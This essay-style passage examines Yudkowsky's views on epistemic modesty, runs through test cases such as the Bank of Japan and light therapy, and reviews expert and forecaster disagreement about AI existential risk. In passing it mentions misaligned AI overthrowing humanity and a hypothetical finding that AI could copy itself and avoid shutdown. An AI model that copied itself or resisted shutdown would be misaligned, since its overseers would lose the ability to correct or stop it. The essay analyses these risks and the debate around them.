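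Yudkowsky answers by looking at incentives, and he sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide don't benefit from deciding well. Sometimes one side knows things the other can't check. Most often, in his view, people are stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone even though everyone would gain by changing together.

The Bank of Japan belongs to the first group. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky writes that its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. An investor who spots a mistake in the bank's policy can't profit from it, because share prices already reflect the mistake, and can't change the policy either. So Yudkowsky would not have been surprised to find the bank competent, or very surprised to find it incompetent.

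This justifies trusting the bank less, but an outsider still needs a way to decide which of its critics to trust. Yudkowsky relied on bloggers whose predictions he had seen come true, and he followed their arguments as best he could. He also worries that readers will take the method too far. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he imagines someone who finds a single cause of inadequacy and concludes from it that he can do better himself.

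Lewis doubts that anyone has shown they can pick the right cases. He compares even the best contrarians to venture capitalists, who beat chance but lose most of their bets. He grants the rationalist community one major success, on AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Lewis consulted, credits Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thinks he overestimates how often institutions fail. Shulman thinks Yudkowsky had researched quantum mechanics carefully but not nutrition, where Yudkowsky endorsed Gary Taubes's theory of obesity and later counted that endorsement among his bad mistakes.

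### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) had been trending downward but then grew by 2.3%.

Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked this against official data. Real GDP had not been falling, except during the global recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change of trend after Kuroda arrived. Unemployment was already falling. Inflation stayed well below the bank's 2% target until 2022, except for a brief jump in 2014 that he attributes to a sales tax rise.

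Sumner, whose blog had helped persuade Yudkowsky, answered in comments that a reader posted below the article. He called the figure of trillions too high, because in the long run the money supply doesn't affect how much a country produces. But he thought there was substantial evidence of a temporary boost. Share prices rose in response to the new policy, unemployment fell well below its level in the 2006 upturn, and growth held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after a similar one in the 1990s. The working-age population was also shrinking faster, so even steady growth was better than it looked.

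Rough arithmetic supports Sumner's claim about the trillions. Japan's economy was worth about $5 trillion a year. If better policy had made it grow one percentage point faster, the extra output would have added up to $1 trillion in about six years.

Another reader argued that since inflation hardly rose, the bank never really carried out the policy Yudkowsky favoured, and his prediction remains untested. Barnett replied that "they didn't go far enough" is different from "they never tried it". If tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial remedy should have had a noticeable effect. This seems right, though a modest effect could easily be missed on a graph of national output.

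Yudkowsky was probably right that the bank should have created more money, and neither Barnett nor Sumner disputes that. He was wrong to think that events in 2013 had confirmed the size of the bank's mistake. The case is also a poor test of modesty, because Nobel laureates and Japan's government had already criticised the bank. Yudkowsky was therefore choosing between experts, and under Lewis's rule he should have been unsure. Even after picking a good economist to follow, he overstated what the economist's theory implied.

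### The light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. An hour a day in front of a light box hadn't helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had. He reasoned that she needed more light and hung up 130 bright LED bulbs at home, for about $600. He had found no published test of the idea, but he didn't take that as a sign that it was bad. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015 and partly disappeared the next winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

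Researchers had already tried something close to this. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life*, a 2011 paper, describes whole rooms of bright light that the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm designed for hormone research and others adapted for treatment. In *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder*, a randomised trial, 13 of the 24 people treated improved by at least half, compared with none of the 24 in the control group. One reader of Yudkowsky's chapter had guessed that someone has usually tried a simple idea like brighter light before, but that it may never reach your family doctor.

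A later trial came closer to testing the idea, using BROAD, a method Sandkühler and colleagues proposed for lighting a whole room at home all day. *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D in Prevention and Treatment*, a 2024 review with a section on light therapy, describes the randomised trial, which had 62 participants. Some had BROAD lighting for six hours a day, and the others sat at a standard light box for 30 minutes. Both groups improved by similar amounts, and the researchers considered the bright room less confining.

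So Yudkowsky's idea seems to work about as well as the usual treatment for the average patient. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and it doesn't show how bright rooms affect people who weren't helped by light boxes, as his wife wasn't. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare light boxes with a home lamp whose parallel beams imitate sunlight. In the book, Yudkowsky predicted only that his method would work often enough to be worth trying, and that prediction has held up fairly well.

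### How many untried ideas are good

One success is weak evidence of how often such ideas work, and Yudkowsky also mentions a failed recipe for a meal-replacement drink. The relevant figure is still the share of good-looking ideas that are actually good. Suppose it is 20 in 1,000 (an invented figure), and society has yet to try 10 of the good ones and 882 of the bad ones. An untried idea then has about a 1% chance of being good.

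This society is badly inadequate, since it has missed half the good ideas. But even if it had missed all 20, an untried idea would be good only about 2% of the time. Analysing incentives can't raise that chance any further, so any more confidence has to come from examining the idea itself. Suppose your own checks pass 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Of the 892 untried ideas, 8 good ones and about 44 bad ones would pass, so an idea that passes has about a 15% chance of being good.

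With a 15% chance of success, a $600 experiment is worth running if success is worth more than $4,000, and relief from severe depression easily is. Someone could therefore buy the bulbs while expecting them to fail. Lewis agrees that it can be worth acting as if the experts are wrong, to find out whether they are, without believing that they are.

### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments measure how well people judge questions whose answers can later be checked. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services began a contest on questions about world events, many of which were settled within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with thousands of volunteers. Averages of many forecasts were more accurate than most contributors' own forecasts, as Finney and Lewis would expect.

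But some people were consistently better than others. The project picked out the top 2% each year and called them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of them kept that rank the following year, far more than would be expected by luck. A person with such a record has good reason to give their own opinion extra weight.

The project improved on a plain average of forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain that each forecaster stays closer to 50% partly because he knows he lacks information that others have. If two people start from even odds and separate evidence brings each to 80%, or 4:1, then multiplying their odds gives 16:1, or about 94%, while averaging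 would leave them at 80%. Adam and Beatrice had already shared all their evidence, so this correction wouldn't apply to them.

The superforecasters earned their reputation by answering many questions that other people scored. Yudkowsky chose the handful of cases in his book himself. They include some failures, but there are too few cases to separate skill from luck.

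## Disagreeing with experts about AI risk

Before about 2015, many researchers worked on making AI more capable, but almost none worked on alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals stay safe as its abilities grow. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky asks whether he should have concluded that there was nothing useful to find, since academics would otherwise have found it already.

How much academics' neglect of a problem should count against it depends on how reliably they take up good problems. Suppose you think a problem is equally likely to be worth working on or not, and academics ignore 95% of worthless problems. If they ignore only 5% of good ones, learning that they have ignored this one should lower your probability that it is worthwhile from 50% to 5%. If they ignore half of the good ones, it should fall only to about 34%. These figures are invented, but Yudkowsky's analysis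 of incentives is in effect an argument that academia is closer to the second case.

### Maude Stevens

Yudkowsky returns to the question in *Hero Licensing*. Pat Modesto concedes that Eliezer might contribute something useful to alignment, because hardly anyone else is trying. A passer-by named Maude Stevens then interrupts. She calls herself the true voice of modesty and thinks it's absurd that contributing to alignment could be easier than writing popular fan fiction.

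Maude first argues that plenty of people already work on the problem, if you count machine ethicists, economists who study technological unemployment, and computer scientists who work on robots with built-in rules. Eliezer answers that none of this work shows how to specify goals for a system smarter than you that can consider far more strategies than you can check. Maude then says that grantmakers must have looked into alignment and judged it a pseudo-problem. Eliezer replies that researchers at all levels discuss it in person and that the most commonly used undergraduate AI textbook covers it. Maude then suggests that the grantmakers plan a major effort once AI reaches some threshold. Eliezer asks where they have published the analysis behind this plan.

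In all three of Maude's stories, respected institutions are already handling the problem. The masked stranger thinks she starts from the feeling that someone of Eliezer's rank can't have spotted an important gap, and reasons backwards to a world without one. He attributes the contrast between her and Pat to status regulation. Pat knows how fan fiction authors rank and is outraged that a newcomer might top them, but doesn't feel that alignment is an especially grand thing to attempt. Maude feels the reverse. Neither asks how many requirements a solution has to satisfy at once, as Eliezer would. But Yudkowsky invented both characters, so they can only illustrate his theory.

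People can change their explanation without rationalising. An economist who hears of a simple scheme for doubling your money every year will assume it has a hidden flaw, and if her first guess about the flaw is wrong, she will look for another. The stranger himself calls this reaction reasonable. But the economist has good grounds for trusting stock prices, and Maude offers no such grounds for trusting grantmakers, who lose nothing if they overlook a good problem.

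A better advocate of deference would ask researchers who had thought about alignment for their views, rather than treat the lack of grants as expert opinion. By Eliezer's account, those researchers disagreed about the size of the risk, so Gregory Lewis's rule of thumb would leave her unsure. Being unsure whether a neglected problem could be catastrophic is a good reason to fund some work on it. She could still argue, as Maude briefly does, that it was too early for such work, since it is hard to make a technology safe before anyone knows how it will work.

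### Neglected, real or nearly certain

Someone who disagrees with experts about AI may be claiming that the problem is neglected, that the risk is real, or that catastrophe is nearly certain. You can check whether the problem is neglected by counting the people who work on it. Even Pat, who defends modesty, accepts that in 2010 only Eliezer's group and an Oxford institute could reasonably claim to be working on alignment.

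Judging whether the risk is real takes expertise, and expert opinion has moved towards Yudkowsky. More than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risk, so a person who defers to experts should now take it seriously. Lewis credits the rationalists with a major success on AI, which seems to be that they were right to take the risk seriously. Most experts who take it seriously don't accept the much stronger claim that catastrophe is nearly certain.

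Yudkowsky does let some people's disagreement about AI affect him. He is sceptical of oracle AI (systems that only answer questions), but he rechecks the idea now and then because Nick Bostrom still thinks it may be important after hearing Yudkowsky's doubts. Bostrom recognised the importance of alignment three years before Yudkowsky did. He also founded a research institute in Oxford after Yudkowsky had confidently concluded that he couldn't get anything done in academia. Yudkowsky doesn't report moving his credence towards Bostrom's by any set amount, but giving the question more attention is a mild form of deference.

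"John", the friend who had questioned Yudkowsky's view of the Bank of Japan, won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

### Garfinkel's critique

In 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay expressing the view that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give his estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, supported this with examples that he openly called cherry-picked:

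- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a small team with little computing power finding a few deep insights and writing a program that could then improve itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and both have been central to progress since.

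Yudkowsky's nanotechnology and 2001 predictions were wrong. They also resemble his current view, since each was a confident forecast that a new technology would soon transform or end human life. But a list of someone's mistakes isn't enough to work out how often he is wrong, and Garfinkel later agreed that he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough. Yudkowsky expected AI too early in 2001 and later lost money by expecting it to improve too slowly. These opposite errors are a reason to be less sure of his forecasts, but not to shift them in a particular direction.

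One alignment researcher replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that some people have no misses to list because they never make a bold claim. The researcher agreed that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident, but argued that deference is mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been early and right about that. Garfinkel answered that his readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%. He argued that being first to notice a danger doesn't make someone good at estimating its size, and that a pioneer may even have been early because he was too confident.

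The researcher also warned that Garfinkel's method favours people who publish their all-things-considered credences. Such credences stay close to the consensus, so they rarely look foolish, but they add little to what others already know. This is a fair point about whom to read, but it doesn't help much in estimating the size of the risk, because a reader still has to correct a pioneer's estimate for overconfidence before using it.

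### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss expert disagreement about AI risk in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio are now outspoken about the danger, while LeCun dismisses it. Hinton's independent assessment is that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone. This is a credence by his own lights, the kind Lewis wants experts to publish.

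Yudkowsky and Soares think this split among experts shows that the field is immature. Practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. A field's immaturity usually keeps people safe. Physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, for example, couldn't have built a bomb. But AI companies can build powerful systems without understanding them, because they grow the systems through training. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

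This is a good answer to anyone who finds the disagreement reassuring, but it doesn't support near-certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that disagreement alone doesn't establish their thesis. If nobody understands these systems well, confident predictions of doom look doubtful, as do confident predictions of safety. They could reply that ignorance makes some failures easy to predict, just as people who don't understand rockets almost certainly won't reach the Moon. That reply works only if a good outcome from AI is about as hard to achieve as a Moon landing, which many other experts dispute.

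A review in Lawfare called the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics accuse them of endangering the world through their own work. The blog post *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"* rejects near-certainty without denying that there is a problem. It jokes about a rival book whose title would promise low odds of anyone dying, along with serious challenges that merit global cooperation.

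Other readers objected to how sure the authors sounded. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, defended them in *The title is reasonable*. He thinks the title is probably true, though he is less confident of it than they are, and he wanted critics to say which specific claims they reject instead of discussing whether Yudkowsky seems too confident. A blunt title may break a norm of social modesty, but that doesn't affect whether its claim is true.

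### What experts and forecasters expect

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave about a 5% probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that such scenarios distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This objection is about how much priority people give these scenarios, so it doesn't show whether the 5% is right.

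People who work on AI risk are more worried. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%.

Deferring to the experts could mean accepting an estimate of 5% or 25%, depending on who counts as an expert. AI safety has the same selection problem that Lewis saw in the philosophy of religion, since people who think AI is harmless rarely devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe. But people who expect AI to kill everyone may be less likely to spend their careers building it. People who know how to train a model aren't necessarily good at predicting what society will do with it.

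Surveys also differ in the events they cover. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking a panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI. Such a catastrophe could leave most people alive, and permanent disempowerment need not kill anyone, so answers about the two aren't directly comparable.

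Some surveys also cover how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive. The summit survey defined it as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median attendee gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its own panel about timing, and about AI's overall effect on human society by 2040 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

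Earlier AI forecasts mostly erred by expecting too little progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers a tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. But participants underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

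This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It is weaker evidence about the danger, because AI could improve quickly and remain under control. John also expected faster progress than Yudkowsky did, so being right about speed doesn't require agreeing with Yudkowsky about doom.

### A two-month argument

If disagreement about AI risk came mostly from ignorance of the other side's arguments, a long discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the outcome in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent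 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

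Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including large falls in population or wellbeing, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40%.

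The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried participants thought survival would require many things to go right, and pointed out that many large animals died out when humans arrived on new continents. Each side therefore thought it was the other's predicted outcome that required a long series of things to happen. Eliezer's objection to Pat's multiplied probabilities applies to both sides.

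Both groups would have learned something from a finding by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions of this kind to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Yudkowsky accepts that when trusted peers understand each other and still disagree, at least one of them is making a mistake, but the experiment can't show which side was wrong. One commenter thought the worried group should have doubted its own argument, because an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. This objection would be stronger if those records covered comparable questions. Another commenter observed that predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than predicting that past patterns will continue.

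An outsider who gives the groups equal weight must still choose how to average their estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. The experiment is also a poor guide to how most researchers would respond, because it had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed.

### A teacher who says 40%

Suppose a teacher with no training in AI reads both sides carefully and concludes that there is a 40% chance of catastrophe. She then learns that a hundred experts, answering the same question, gave a median of 5%. Suppose their average was also 5%. (All these figures are invented.)

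Lewis would give her own opinion no more weight than that of one expert. Averaging her 40% with the 100 experts' 5% gives (100 × 5 + 40)/101, or about 5.3%, so her all-things-considered credence should be close to 5%. If the experts' answers ranged from almost zero to over 50%, he would also warn her not to put much confidence in that figure. Treating the whole survey as a single peer, which would move her to 22.5%, would make sense only if the experts had all copied the same source.

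Yudkowsky wouldn't give her a formula. Besides studying the arguments, she would have to ask how the experts reached their numbers and how well her own past predictions have turned out. If most of the experts had answered without much thought, she might lower her estimate only to 30%. If they had studied the same arguments and had better forecasting records than she does, she should lower it much further, for the same reason that Yudkowsky now hesitates to disagree with Anna Salamon. This approach is risky because someone who misread the arguments may also misjudge the experts.

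Lewis would want her to say publicly that her own reading suggests 40% but that she would bet at about 5%. Yudkowsky would want her to state her actual estimate and defend it without first proving that she has the standing to hold one. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, another part of the book's supplement, he and Soares write that officials who already share their concerns can't solve the problem unless many more get involved. Someone who hides her estimate makes it harder to get those others involved.

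Social modesty affects only how she states her view. Mentioning that she is a teacher is polite and helps listeners judge how much weight to give her opinion. But if she still believes 40% and says 5% to avoid seeming arrogant, she misleads them into thinking she independently agrees with the survey.

What the teacher should do depends on her options. Suppose her donation to AI safety would remove a tenth of the risk, which is far more than one teacher's money could be expected to do. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 40%, the donation would lower it by 4 percentage points. If she puts it at 5%, the donation would lower it by half a point. If the same money could lower the chance of an equally bad pandemic by one point, she should give to AI safety under the 40% estimate and to pandemic prevention under the 5% estimate. Lewis allows for testing whether the experts are wrong, but this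 helps a researcher with a new idea more than a donor.

Either number is probably high enough to justify actions that take little effort, such as writing to a politician in favour of safety testing. In *Hero Licensing*, Eliezer refuses to justify a project by its importance when the chance of success is 0.0001%, but 5% is 50,000 times as large. If the pandemic donation lowered the risk by only 0.3 points, AI safety would be the better choice at either credence, so she could donate without first deciding how modest to be.
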